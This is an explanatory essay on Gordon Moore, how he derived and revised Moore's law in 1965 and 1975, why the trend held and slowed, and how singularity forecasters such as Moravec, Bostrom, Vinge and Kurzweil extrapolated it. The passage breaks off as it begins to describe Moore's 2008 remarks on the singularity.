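# Gordon Moore, Moore's law and his doubts about a technological singularity

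## How Moore made his projections of 1965 and 1975

Gordon Moore (1929–2023) was an American chemist and businessman who co-founded two leading makers of computer chips, Fairchild Semiconductor and Intel. He is best known for Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate. In 1965 he put that rate at once a year, and in 1975 he revised it to about once every two years. The law matters to debates about artificial intelligence because later writers used the trend to predict when machines would become more intelligent than people, and when a "technological singularity" would occur, in which such machines would improve themselves too fast for anyone to foresee the future. Moore was sceptical of the idea of a singularity.

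Moore grew up in Pescadero, a small farming town south of San Francisco, and took a doctorate in chemistry at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), where he used infrared light to study the structure of small molecules. At his first job, in a government laboratory run by Johns Hopkins University, he worked out that each word of his published papers cost the taxpayer about $5, as he told Morrow (2000) in *Gordon Moore Oral History*, and he went looking for something more practical. William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, hired him in 1956. A year later Moore and seven colleagues left and founded Fairchild. According to the career record in the Science History Institute's *Oral history interview with Gordon E. Moore and Jay T. Last*, he directed Fairchild's research from 1959 to 1968, then co-founded Intel and was its chief executive from 1975 to 1987. In 2000 he and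 his wife Betty set up a foundation for conservation and science with a gift of about $5 billion.

### The 1965 article as an argument about cost

A chip, or integrated circuit, is an electronic circuit with all its components made together on one piece of silicon. The components are transistors, which switch or amplify current, and simpler parts such as resistors and diodes. Factories process many chips at once on a thin disc of silicon, called a wafer, and then cut it up. Some of the chips are defective, and the share that work is called the yield.

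In the mid-1960s chips were hard to sell. Moore (2006) recalled in *Moore's Law at 40* that the military was the main buyer and that a chip cost significantly more than the same circuit wired up from separate parts. Customers also disliked being unable to test each transistor individually. Only 10 to 20 percent of the transistors made at the time worked, so critics raised 0.2 to the eighth power and calculated that fewer than three in a million eight-transistor circuits would work. This calculation assumes that each transistor fails independently of its neighbours. By 1965 ordinary chips already had yields about as good as those of single transistors.

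The magazine *Electronics* asked Moore to predict the next ten years of the components business for its 35th anniversary issue. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) argued that chips would become the cheap way to make electronics. A small piece of silicon in a package costs roughly the same to make whether it carries five components or ten, so for simple circuits, doubling the number of components nearly halves the cost of each. But each added component also increases the chance of a defect, which lowers the yield and spreads the cost of the failed chips over fewer working ones. Past a certain size, this loss outweighs the savings and the cost per component rises again. The cost per component therefore follows a U-shaped curve, and at any given time there is a chip size that minimizes it.

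A toy version shows how the two effects trade off (the formula is an illustration and does not come from Moore). Let F be the cost of making one chip, n the number of components on it and Y the yield. Each working component then costs

F / (n × Y).

Suppose that a chip with n components has a yield of Y = e^(−n/50). The cost per component is then lowest at 50 components. A chip with 10 costs over twice as much per component, because the fixed cost is spread over so few, and a chip with 200 costs five times as much, because almost no chips that size work. If engineers halve the rate of defects, so that Y = e^(−n/100), the cheapest size per component rises to 100 components and the cost of each one halves, while the cost of a whole working chip at the cheapest size stays the same.

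Moore estimated his curves of manufacturing cost per component from what he knew of the factory. In 1962 the lowest point on the curve was at about ten components per chip, as Moore (1995) later noted in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*. In the 1965 article it was at 50. For 1970 he expected about 1,000 components, each costing a tenth as much to make as in 1965. He did not state the cost of a whole chip, but these figures imply that a 1970 chip would have twenty times as many components as a 1965 chip for twice the cost (1,000 × 0.1 = 100 units, compared with 50 × 1 = 50). For 1975 he projected 65,000 components.

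In much of the rest of the article, Moore checks whether physical limits would prevent a chip from holding 65,000 components. Engineers could already place transistors two thousandths of an inch apart, or 250,000 to the square inch, so 65,000 would need only about a quarter of a square inch, and wafers were an inch or more across. Moore, a chemist, wrote that yield faced no barrier like the equilibrium limits on a chemical reaction and that improving it needed only engineering effort. Heat looked manageable because a flat chip has a cooling surface close to every component.

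Moore was less sure that anybody would want such chips. His cost curve leaves out the cost of designing a large circuit, which has to be spread over many copies or cut by automating the work. He allowed that it might be cheaper to build large systems out of smaller chips in separate packages. In a 2005 conversation that Microprocessor Report (2005) transcribed, Moore said that when he and Robert Noyce started Intel in 1968, the industry could build much more complex chips than made sense. A large chip tended to have one use in one computer, and the world built about 10,000 computers a year, so design costs were far larger than all the others. Intel avoided this problem by making memory, which every digital system needs in quantity.

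### Five points and a straight line

The figure of 65,000 came from a second graph, in which Moore plotted components per chip against the year on a scale where each step up is a doubling. The first point was Fairchild's planar transistor of 1959, which was a single component and not an integrated circuit. He included it because chips developed from its manufacturing process. Next came several chips from Fairchild's Micrologic family. The last point was an unreleased device of about 60 components in Fairchild's laboratory. Mollick (2006), in a history of the law, and the Computer History Museum's *1965* both count five points. *1965* also traces the line to an internal paper that Moore wrote before the article.

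Sixty is close to 64, or 2^6, so the line rises from 2^0 in 1959 to 2^6 in 1965, doubling every year. Moore extended the line another ten years, to 1975, although his data covered only six. Ten more doublings gave 2^16, or 65,536.

The two graphs also disagree slightly. The cost curves put the chip with the lowest cost per component in 1970 at about 1,000 components, but the doubling line passes through 2^11, or 2,048, in that year. One reason may be that the cost curves show the cheapest size, while the doubling line runs through actual products. Moore's justification, spelled out in 1995, was that costs rise so steeply beyond the bottom of the curve that the most complex chip on the market could never be much bigger than the cheapest one. That seems reasonable as an approximation, and a factor of two does not weaken the argument that electronics will get cheap.

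Moore did not present his projection as a law of nature. He expected the rate to hold in the short term and called it "a bit more uncertain" over the longer term, though he saw no reason for it to change much for at least ten years. He gave no figure for any year after 1975. When Gibbs (1997), in *Gordon E. Moore*, asked whether he had honestly believed in the ten-year extrapolation, Moore said he had no real sense of how precise it was and that its precision had not mattered to his argument.

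At a conference in New York in 1964, one executive predicted that the industry would produce 750 million logic gates a year (a gate is a small circuit that performs one logical operation). Another predicted 250,000 gates on a single wafer, and a third predicted that a finished wafer would cost $10. Together, these forecasts implied that 3,000 wafers, costing $30,000 in total, would supply the whole world for a year, so at least one of them seemed wrong. Moore thought the first forecast perceptive and the second ridiculous, but the industry went on to achieve 250,000 gates on a wafer and to produce far more than 750 million gates a year.

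### The 1975 paper

Ten years after his 1965 projection, Moore compared it with newer data. The new points fell fairly close to his line. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) reported that complexity had approximately doubled every year since the first chips.

The chip at the top of the 1975 graph was a memory that stored 16,384 bits in a charge-coupled device (CCD), which holds information as packets of electric charge and passes them from cell to cell. Moore counted it as about 32,000 components, half of the 65,000 he had projected. With the count doubling every year, that is an error of only one year in ten. His choice of chips is a bigger problem. Mollick points out that the graph is empty between 1965 and 1968, and quotes Moore's explanation from 1979 that it was hard to find products from those years that came close to the potential limit. Had he plotted the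 chips that were on sale, they would have fallen below the line. The graph tracked the most complex chips factories could make, and for a few years hardly anyone sold such chips because of design costs.

The 1975 paper is a better piece of forecasting than the 1965 article because Moore asked what had caused the growth in components per chip and whether each cause could continue. He assumed annual doubling since 1959, which gives sixteen doublings or about 65,000-fold growth, and divided that growth among its causes.

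Moore attributed part of the growth to larger chips. As factories reduced the density of defects on a wafer, they could make bigger chips and still get an acceptable yield, and the area of the most complex chips had grown about 20-fold. Finer lines also contributed. The first chips of 1961 had lines about 25 micrometres wide, and the 1975 memory had lines of 5. Shrinking the lines and the gaps between them shrinks a component in both directions, so the number that fit in a given area rises with the square of the reduction. Moore estimated this contribution at about 32-fold from the trend over the whole period. Together, the two factors account for 640-fold growth, and he credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness". Designers had removed areas of silicon used only to separate or connect components, and had shrunk the components themselves towards the smallest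 size that the process allowed.

| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Factor | Doublings | Moore's outlook in 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | about 20 | 4.3 | trend continues |
| Finer lines | about 32 | 5.0 | trend continues |
| Better circuit and device design | about 100 | 6.7 | at most another factor of 4 |
| All three | about 65,000 | 16 | doubling every two years by about 1980 |

Moore measured the other two factors and attributed the remaining factor of 100 to cleverness, so any error in the total ends up in that number. If the total is the 32,000 components of the actual 1975 chip, the factor for cleverness falls to about 50. The forecast does not depend on the size of this factor, because its main claim is that cleverness was about to stop contributing.

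Moore expected chip area to keep growing, to a square about 0.3 inches on a side by 1980, because defects were not fundamental and factories could keep reducing them as long as it was profitable. Line widths were still far from any limit set by atoms or by the charge of the electron, and he saw room for another improvement at least as large as that of the previous fifteen years. He saw less room for gains from clever design, because the working areas in a CCD memory already lie side by side, with no contacts inside the array and almost no wasted space to remove. He allowed a further factor of four at most, or two doublings, compared with nearly seven doublings since 1959.

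Without cleverness, the remaining sources of progress were larger chips and finer lines. Multiplying their factors means adding their doublings, so together they had supplied 4.3 + 5.0 = 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 1.7 years. Moore wrote that the new slope "might approximate a doubling every two years" by the end of the decade. The difference between 1.7 and two comes from rounding. He explained in 1995 that these two sources had supplied "more like 60 percent" of the progress, but he had treated cleverness as half because he did not trust the data that far. Removing half of one doubling a year leaves one doubling every two years.

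Moore's forecast went wrong by putting the change of slope too late. He knew that Intel had a CCD memory with four times the capacity nearly ready to announce, and another four times larger again in development. He expected these to keep the industry on the old line for a while, so he allowed about five years for the slope to change. Engineers then discovered that alpha particles from traces of radioactive material in a chip's packaging could wipe out the stored charge, and CCDs were especially sensitive to this. Intel never brought its larger CCD memories to market, and the slope changed at once.

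The mistake inflated Moore's prediction of "several million components" within ten years. Doubling 32,000 components every year from 1975 to 1980 and every two years after that gives about six million in 1985, while doubling every two years from 1975 gives about one million. Around 1985 Intel had only just finished designing its first one-megabit DRAM, the standard kind of computer memory chip, which has one transistor and one capacitor for each bit. That makes about a million transistors, or two million components if the capacitors count, as they did in 1965. The prediction was therefore too high by a factor of roughly three to six. Almost all of the excess came from expecting the slowdown in 1980 rather than 1975, since the new rate of doubling every two years was about right.

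Moore wrote of this in 2006 that he "knew too much." Mollick criticizes both forecasts on the grounds that some of their accuracy came from Moore seeing products a year or two before outsiders did. This is fair for the last point on the 1965 graph. But knowing about next year's chip doesn't help much in predicting a chip ten years away, and in 1975 Moore's inside knowledge made his forecast worse.

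By 1995 Moore thought he should have trusted his own calculations, because actual growth had followed the combined trend of chip area and line width more closely than the two-year rule. The 64-megabit DRAM, then about to go on sale, had about 67 million transistors, which is eleven doublings from the 32,000 components of 1975, or one every 1.8 years. The 1975 paper's extrapolation of wafer size was less accurate. Moore had remarked that wafers were growing about as fast as chips and would probably continue to. A colleague later told him that this implied a wafer 57 inches across by 2000, but actual wafers reached 300 millimetres, or about 12 inches.

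### The name, and the 18 months

The name "Moore's law" came from Carver Mead, a Caltech professor and friend of Moore's since about 1959, rather than from Moore himself. The date is less certain. Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law* puts it in the early 1970s. Mollick found that Noyce was the first to use the name in a general publication, in 1977, and reports that Moore credited Mead with coining it a year or two earlier. In 2006, Moore recalled that the name followed his 1975 speech, which fits the later date better. By then it covered two forecasts with different doubling times, and the period covered by the first had already ended.

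A third doubling time, 18 months, became at least as well known as the other two, but Moore told Gibbs, "I never said 18 months." The figure came from David House, an Intel executive. Benard (2013), in *Moore's Law, Part 1*, explains that House was predicting chip performance, which improves both because a chip has more transistors and because each of them works faster. Performance doubling every 18 months is consistent with the number of transistors doubling every 24 months if speed and other improvements add about 26 percent over the same 24 months.

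People who quote the law often mix up these versions, which diverge widely over long periods. In ten years, a quantity grows 32-fold if it doubles every two years, about 100-fold if it doubles every 18 months, and 1,024-fold if it doubles every year, the rate Moore originally projected.

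## Why the trend held, and how it slowed

According to Physics World, the number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly every two years for decades, but growth has been slower since the mid-2010s. Few exponential trends last that long. This one did partly because smaller transistors were better in almost every respect, so each step paid for itself. The industry also came to plan its work around its past rate of progress.

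### What a smaller transistor used to offer

"By making things smaller, everything gets better," Moore told Courtland (2015) in *The Law That's Not a Law*. In his 40-year retrospective, he pointed out that finished silicon had sold for about a billion dollars an acre, or $25 a square centimetre, for as long as he had been in the business, so fitting twice as many transistors into the same area halved the price of each. Each new generation of manufacturing technology cut the width of the lines on a chip to about 0.7 of the previous width, which roughly halved the area of a transistor (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5). In *Keynote Transcript*, a lecture to circuit engineers, Moore (2003) estimated that the average price of a transistor had dropped over 35 years from about a dollar to one five-millionth of a dollar.

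The gains in speed and power have a separate explanation, which engineers call Dennard scaling after Robert Dennard of IBM, who worked out the rules with colleagues in 1974. Smaller transistors switch faster and can run at lower voltages, as the Simons Foundation's *A Reckoning for Moore's Law* (2020) explains. The power that a transistor uses in switching is proportional to

C × V² × f,

where C is its capacitance (the charge needed to raise it by one volt), V is the supply voltage and f is how often it switches. Suppose that engineers reduce every dimension, and the voltage as well, to 0.7 of the old value. Then C falls to 0.7, V² falls to about 0.5, and f can rise to 1.4, because the smaller transistor switches faster. Multiplied together, these give half the old power. Twice as many transistors now fit in the same area, each using half as much power, so the chip gets no hotter even though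 it has twice the transistors and each is 1.4 times as fast.

All of this depends on lowering the voltage. The table applies the same formula to a generation in which the voltage does not change.

| Change in one generation | Voltage falls to 0.7 | Voltage fixed, speed rises | Voltage fixed, speed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching frequency | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 1 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 0.7 |
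| Transistors per area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Heat per area | × 1 | × 2 | × 1.4 |

Voltage could not keep falling because a transistor never switches off completely. Lowering the supply voltage means lowering the threshold at which the transistor turns on, and the current that leaks through in the off state grows exponentially as the threshold falls. In 2003 Moore called the supply voltage the industry's best tool against power consumption. It had dropped from 12 volts to 5 and then further, and he guessed it would stop at around one volt. Electrons were also leaking through the insulating layer inside each transistor, which by then was 1.2 nanometres thick, no more than a couple of molecules. Intel had an experimental material that cut leakage through the insulator more than a hundredfold, but it did not reduce the off-state leakage caused by lower thresholds.

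According to the Simons Foundation, clock speeds, the rate at which processors step through their work, stopped improving in 2005. In a lecture two years earlier, Moore had shown a graph of Intel processors doubling in performance about every 20 months since 1971, and he saw no sign of slowing. In the same lecture he described the power problem that would soon end this trend. Chipmakers responded by putting several processors on one chip, which speeds up only programs that can divide their work into parallel parts. The scaling rule that had made extra transistors so useful no longer held, but Moore's law continued, with the number of transistors growing at nearly the old rate for another decade.

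### A forecast that became a target

Moore wrote in the retrospective that nobody in the industry analysed its pace in the early years. Engineers then noticed a pattern, with a new generation of technology arriving about every three years, and "deliberately tried to continue it". The Semiconductor Industry Association wrote the three-year interval into a roadmap, a shared plan for future chip technology. Such a plan is useful even if its dates are somewhat arbitrary, because a chipmaker cannot start a new generation until other firms have the printing machines and materials ready, and those firms do not want to finish years before anyone will buy. Moore told Courtland that he grew more comfortable with the name "Moore's law" once the law "almost drove the semiconductor industry" instead of only recording its progress.

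IEEE Spectrum's *Remembering the Legacy of Trailblazing Technologist Gordon Moore* calls the law a self-fulfilling prophecy. A graph of the trend cannot show whether growth would have been different if nobody had known about the law, but the early history helps. Components per chip doubled every year until 1975, faster than at any time since, and Moore told Mollick that he doubted anybody was planning a business around the projection that year. If he was right, the law did not cause that early growth.

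There is better evidence that Moore's law influenced the industry in later decades. Moore wrote that once chipmakers recognized that everyone was on a three-year cycle, they moved to a two-year cycle to get ahead of each other. Knowing the trend clearly changed what firms did, but a self-fulfilling prophecy would have kept them at three years. They seem to have used the roadmap as a baseline and competed to move faster.

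Mollick's history supports this reading, because in it competition from Japan is the main thing that kept firms on pace. When memory chips moved from 16 to 64 kilobits around 1980, American manufacturers tried new techniques meant to prepare them for the generation after that, ran into trouble and were late. Japanese firms enlarged their existing designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. Costs fell quickly with volume, so whoever came first could undercut the rest, and by 1983 Japanese firms held three-quarters of the world DRAM market. Mollick argues that a few years earlier the American delay would have postponed the whole generation of chips. After Japan's entry, a firm lost money if it fell behind the usual pace or if it attempted too large an advance and was delayed, whether or not its managers had heard of Moore's law.

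Mollick also argues that the law looks accurate because people kept changing it, making it several laws in succession. This undercuts the single "50-year-long winning streak" described in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*. He is persuasive that people changed what they counted. Processors, which pack transistors less densely than memory chips, had dropped out of the graphs in favour of memory chips by the early 1980s. They later returned, often measured by speed instead of number of transistors.

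His case is weaker on the rate. He fitted a curve to 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, found that transistors per square millimetre doubled about every 26 months, and concluded that the industry settled on the law's rate only after the law was famous. But Moore's law counts components on the whole chip, so his measure leaves out growth in chip size. Moore had also announced the slower rate in 1975, before the data showed it.

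The strongest evidence against a purely social explanation is that the industry missed some of its targets. Every processor maker wanted higher clock speeds after 2005, but none could keep the old trend going. According to *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, slides by the Stanford computer scientist Hennessy (2026), the roadmap lasted 25 years and ended about ten years ago because it had become too hard. Planning could coordinate the timing of steps that were physically and financially possible, and it probably made some of them happen sooner.

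### Moore on the end of the law

TechInsights gives the title of the 2003 lecture as "No Exponential is Forever – But Forever can be Delayed". Moore argued that no physical quantity can grow exponentially without end, because the projection always becomes absurd. He had once projected the chip industry's revenue and the world's total output, and the lines crossed in 2017, when chips would have been the entire economy. He told the engineers that their job was "delaying forever".

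Moore was wary of naming a limit because he had been wrong so often. He once believed that factories would never print lines narrower than about one micrometre, since it is hard to form an image of anything smaller than the wavelength of the light. Then he expected them to stop at a quarter of a micrometre, but by 2003 they were mass-producing chips with a 90-nanometre process. Around 1968 he calculated that insulating layers thinner than 100 nanometres would be too uneven to work. He assumed that atoms would settle at random, but the chemical reaction that forms the layer keeps it even. In the lecture he thought another decade of progress was "probably straightforward" and expected the trend to fade gradually rather than stop abruptly.

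Moore was more optimistic in the retrospective, published in 2006. People had asked him at least a hundred times that year when the trend would end, and he answered, "Not very soon." He had always been able to see how engineers would achieve the next two or three generations, and now he could see four, though he added that he could see only a decade or so ahead.

By 2015 Moore's view had changed, and he saw the law "dying here in the next decade or so". When Courtland told him that he had predicted its end several times, Moore replied that he had "never quite predicted the end of it". He had only said that some kind of wall seemed to stand a couple of generations away, and "those walls keep receding". This time he named two limits that he did not see how anyone would get around. He credited both to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had mentioned them after a talk in Silicon Valley. The first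 is that matter consists of atoms, so a layer a few molecules thick cannot get much thinner. Moore thought the industry was very close to this limit. The second is the speed of light, which can travel only 10 centimetres per cycle in a processor running at three billion cycles a second.

On all three occasions Moore could see about ten years ahead, and he was mostly right over that span. Progress did continue for a decade after 2003, and it slowed in the decade after 2015, though "dying" is too strong a word. He may have been wrong about the order of events. When Courtland asked whether an economic law would end for economic reasons, Moore expected the end to be technological, with manufacturers still cutting costs after they could no longer shrink anything. Transistor counts are still rising, but the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) finds that manufacturing cost per unit of area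 has risen and that the cost and energy advantages of scaling have nearly stopped. If the price of an acre of silicon doubles when the number of transistors on it doubles, each transistor costs the same.

### Where the trend stands in 2026

Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computers, compared the number of transistors on processors from 1975 to 2025 with a line that doubles every two years. In *What's next for computing?*, Koomey (2026) concludes that Moore's law is "definitely slowing". His data come from a public database of ordinary and graphics processors that he and researchers at MIT built and released on November 17, 2026 (Koomey, 2026, *MIT processor database just released*).

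By contrast, The Stochastic Parrot's automated analysis, *Moore's law, checked against 247 real chips* (2026), found no statistically significant slowdown. It used the transistor counts listed on Wikipedia for 1970 to 2026, which doubled every 2.12 years overall. When the data are split at the median year, the doubling time lengthens from 2.08 years to 2.44 (p = 0.16). This is weak evidence against a slowdown, because the later chips vary so much that the test could easily miss one. If the slowdown is real, it matters, because doubling every 2.44 years gives 17-fold growth in ten years, compared with 32-fold for doubling every two years. Koomey's curated data deserve more weight. Neither count measures shrinking directly, since a manufacturer can also add transistors by making a bigger chip.

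The names of chip generations once matched a real dimension of the transistor, but they are no longer a guide to its size. Splitting Infinity's *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)*, a blog essay, notes that the industry kept shrinking the names on the old schedule after the transistors fell behind, and that a transistor on a "2 nm" chip measures closer to 45 nanometres. The arrival of "2 nm" chips therefore does not refute the Simons Foundation's 2020 statement that features below five nanometres would probably be impossible because electrons tunnel through such narrow gaps.

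Engineers can also make progress by stacking transistors or whole chips, or by joining several chips in one package so that they work almost as a single large one. In June 2026 IBM unveiled a prototype with what it calls a nanostack architecture, which doubles transistor density. Stacking adds transistors without shrinking them, but each layer adds manufacturing steps. Stacking also gives up an advantage that Moore relied on in 1965, that every component on a flat chip lies close to a cooling surface.

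Specialised chips get more computation from the same number of transistors. An ordinary processor spends much of its energy on fetching instructions and controlling their execution. A chip designed for one kind of task can apply a single instruction to many numbers at once and do more arithmetic each time it reads from memory. Hennessy's slides present such designs as the winners now that the time between chip generations is growing. The gain is large, but designers can remove a given piece of overhead only once, as Moore argued in 1975 about wasted space on chips.

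None of these methods is near the ultimate limits of physics. *MIT Technology Review Says Computing's Easy Gains Are Ending* (2026), a news summary of an analysis the magazine published in October, lists several trends that have faltered together, including computation per unit of energy, magnetic storage density and the capacity of optical fibre. It also says today's chips operate at less than a million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. A factor of a million is about 20 doublings, or 40 years at one doubling every two years. That leaves plenty of room in principle, but the limits Moore discussed were those of silicon transistors, and nobody has yet shown a replacement that improves as steadily.

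### How well such trends predict

Other technologies have followed steady exponential trends too, so researchers can check how well extrapolation usually works. Nagy, Farmer, Bui and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected cost and production data for 62 technologies. They fitted several formulas to the early part of each record and compared the forecasts with what happened later. Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles, gave the best forecasts. A generalized Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, was nearly as accurate. The two are hard to tell apart because production tends to grow exponentially. If production stopped growing, costs would fall more slowly under Wright's law than under Moore's.

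Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, worked out how fast the errors grow, using 53 technologies. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that it changes each year by a fixed average amount plus a random shock. In the simplest version, with independent shocks of typical size K, a forecaster who estimates the average from m years of data and looks τ years ahead should expect a typical error of

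K × √(τ + τ²/m).

The first term under the root comes from future shocks, which partly cancel out. The second comes from a slight error in the estimated trend, which builds up every year. With ten years of data and shocks of about 10 percent, a forecast is typically off by a factor of 1.1 after one year, 1.6 after ten and 3 after thirty. The full model also allows for shocks that are correlated from one year to the next.

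The formula assumes that the underlying average stays the same. Moore's data in 1975 lay close to a straight line, so the formula would have given narrow margins of error. But extending that line to 1985 would have overshot by a factor of about 32. Moore avoided most of that error by breaking the trend down into its causes.

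## Forecasts of a singularity and Moore's reply

Moore projected his trend ten years ahead in 1965 and again in 1975. Other writers extended it by thirty years or more to predict when machines would become more intelligent than people. They treated the brain as a computer, estimated its speed, and calculated when chip progress would produce an equally fast machine.

### Counting doublings up to the brain

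The method needs three numbers: B, the operations per second that would match a human brain; M, the speed of a machine available today; and d, the doubling time. The wait is then

d × log₂(B / M),

where the logarithm counts the doublings needed to close the gap. Suppose the brain is 1,000 times as fast as today's machine. Ten doublings give a factor of 1,024, so the machine catches up in 10 years if speed doubles every 12 months, 15 years if it doubles every 18 months, and 20 years if it doubles every 24. The choice between versions of Moore's law can therefore double the wait. Errors about the brain matter less. If the true value of B is ten times higher than the estimate, that adds 3.3 doublings, or roughly three to seven years.

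The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 5,000 synapses (connections) per neuron, 100 signals a second per synapse and 5 bits per signal. That makes 2.5 × 10^17 operations a second, which he rounded to 10^17. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12, so the unrounded gap was about 170,000-fold, or 17.3 doublings. This matches his dates for brain-level supercomputers, 2015 with a 12-month doubling time and 2024 with 18 months. He considered 10^17 an upper bound, because large groups of neurons often fire together and many of their signals are redundant. With a lower estimate of 10^14, he got 2004 to 2008. But he thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years, and both dates from his upper bound were further away than that.

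The lower estimate came from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who had been revising it since the 1970s. In 1974 he compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and arrived at a trillion (10^12) operations a second, as he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004). For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he started instead from the retina, which detects edges and motion. Programmers knew how much computation a robot needed to do the same. Moravec put the retina's work at a billion operations a second and scaled up by the number of neurons to get 10 trillion for the whole brain. If computing costs kept falling, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

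Ten years later, Moravec scaled by volume instead, because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he allowed 100 computer instructions for each detection, a million detections per image and ten images a second, which again came to a billion instructions a second for the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so his estimate for the whole brain rose to 100 trillion. This was a hundred times his 1974 figure, but computing costs had started to fall faster in the 1990s, and he still expected a $1,000 machine to reach it by about 2030.

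Moravec's approach has the advantage of comparing a brain and a computer on the same job, but its weakness is that it assumes the rest of the brain works like the retina. Steven Rose, a neurobiologist at the Open University, suspected that computation also happens above and below the level of neurons, through genetic and hormonal processes, which would make the brain's total computation many orders of magnitude higher. If it were ten orders of magnitude higher, computers would need 33 more doublings to match it, so the brain estimate would greatly affect the forecast after all.

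### Vinge's window and Kurzweil's answer to the end of Moore's law

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, made the singularity widely known with a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) defined it by the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. Vinge based his forecast "largely" on the steady trend in computer hardware, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He did not calculate these dates from a single estimate of the brain's computing power. Besides AI, he counted computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biological enhancement as possible routes.

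Vinge drew on the mathematician I. J. Good to describe what would happen next. Good had argued in the 1960s that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at every such activity could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". In this argument, Moore's law is needed only to reach the first such machine. After that, the machines would drive progress, and Vinge expected each generation to take less time than the last.

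Vinge also wrote that if the singularity were not going to happen, people would see hardware performance begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the design work that further improvement required. Clock speeds did stop rising in 2005, but because of heat and leaking current, so this is weak evidence against his forecast.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, expected Moore's law to end and did not think it mattered. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he wrote that the law would die "no later than the year 2019", when transistors would be a few atoms wide. But he tracked a broader measure, the calculations per second that $1,000 buys, for 49 machines going back to the 1890 US census. Growth continued through five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and chips. Each technology follows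 an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then levelling off, and in Kurzweil's account a new one then takes over. He expected three-dimensional circuits to come next. The growth also seemed to be speeding up, from a doubling every three years before 1950 to one every year by 2001.

Kurzweil offered a small mathematical model to explain this, in which V is the computing power that a dollar buys and W is the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V because engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. W therefore grows at a rate proportional to itself, which is exponential growth. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, the growth rate keeps rising.

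The result depends heavily on the first assumption. If improvements instead get harder to find, so that V grows only as the square root of W, then W grows as the square of time and V grows linearly rather than exponentially. Kurzweil argued that his assumption was conservative because separate innovations multiply each other's effects. Larger chips and finer lines did so in Moore's 1975 analysis, but Moore expected another of his factors, clever design, to run out. Four past changes of technology are some evidence that a fifth will come, but they do not show that it will arrive on time or improve as fast.

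Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 operations a second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) gives his better-known dates of 2029 for AI able to do anything a person can and 2045 for a singularity, when people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. By then Kurzweil was using "singularity" for a later and much larger change than Vinge's, which partly explains the gap between 2030 and 2045.

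### How the hardware dates turned out

The supercomputer forecasts did well. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured over 10 trillion operations a second, which met Moravec's 1988 target years early. Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach 100 trillion between 2004 and 2008, and IBM's BlueGene/L passed that in 2005. He expected them to reach his upper estimate between 2015 and 2024, and Japan's Fugaku passed it in 2020. Kurzweil expected a supercomputer to match his estimate of the brain's computing power by 2010, and one did about three years late. Some of this growth came from bigger and more expensive machines rather than better chips.

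The forecasts for cheap computers are a stricter test of the chip trend. A graphics card that sold for $1,600 in 2022 performs about 80 trillion operations a second at standard precision, or 50 trillion per $1,000. That beats Moravec's 1988 target for 2030 but is only 1/400 of what Kurzweil forecast for 2023. The card is faster at the less precise arithmetic that neural networks use, but it still falls short of Kurzweil's forecast. His fitted curve requires about 22 doublings between 2000 and 2023, or almost one a year, a pace the industry did not keep up.

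Some hardware became as powerful as forecast on time, but it did not bring human-level intelligence. By Moravec's estimate, BlueGene/L was as powerful as a brain, but nobody in 2005 knew how to program it to hold an ordinary conversation. The forecasters had expected such a gap. Kurzweil called brain-level hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition". Vinge thought the software would take many false starts, so he expected intelligent machines only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

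Moravec (1998) made the most direct argument for linking hardware to ability. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* argues that AI performance tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware. For decades, AI researchers worked with computers that did about a million instructions a second. When they got machines a hundred times faster in the 1990s, robots began to do things that had been out of reach, such as driving long distances at speed. Moravec's former adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had held that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs.

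Kurzweil proposed to obtain the software by scanning a brain in detail and copying its design, with robots the size of blood cells doing the scanning by 2030. Bostrom put more weight on artificial neural networks that learn from experience, which is much closer to what happened. But he doubted that backpropagation, the usual way of training such networks, would work well in networks of more than a few thousand neurons, and developers now use it to train the largest models. The forecasters were right that more computing power would matter, but they could not calculate when somebody would find a method that made good use of it.

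### What Moore said in 2008

IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, published a special report on the singularity in June 2008. Nanowerk's *The singularity* (2008) lists its articles on economics, consciousness, robotics and nanotechnology. In his introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, the editor Glenn Zorpette compared the hope of uploading one's mind to a computer with the old wish to escape death. He described the singularity as a chain reaction in which the first computer more intelligent than humans leads to still more intelligent ones, with each generation taking weeks or days.

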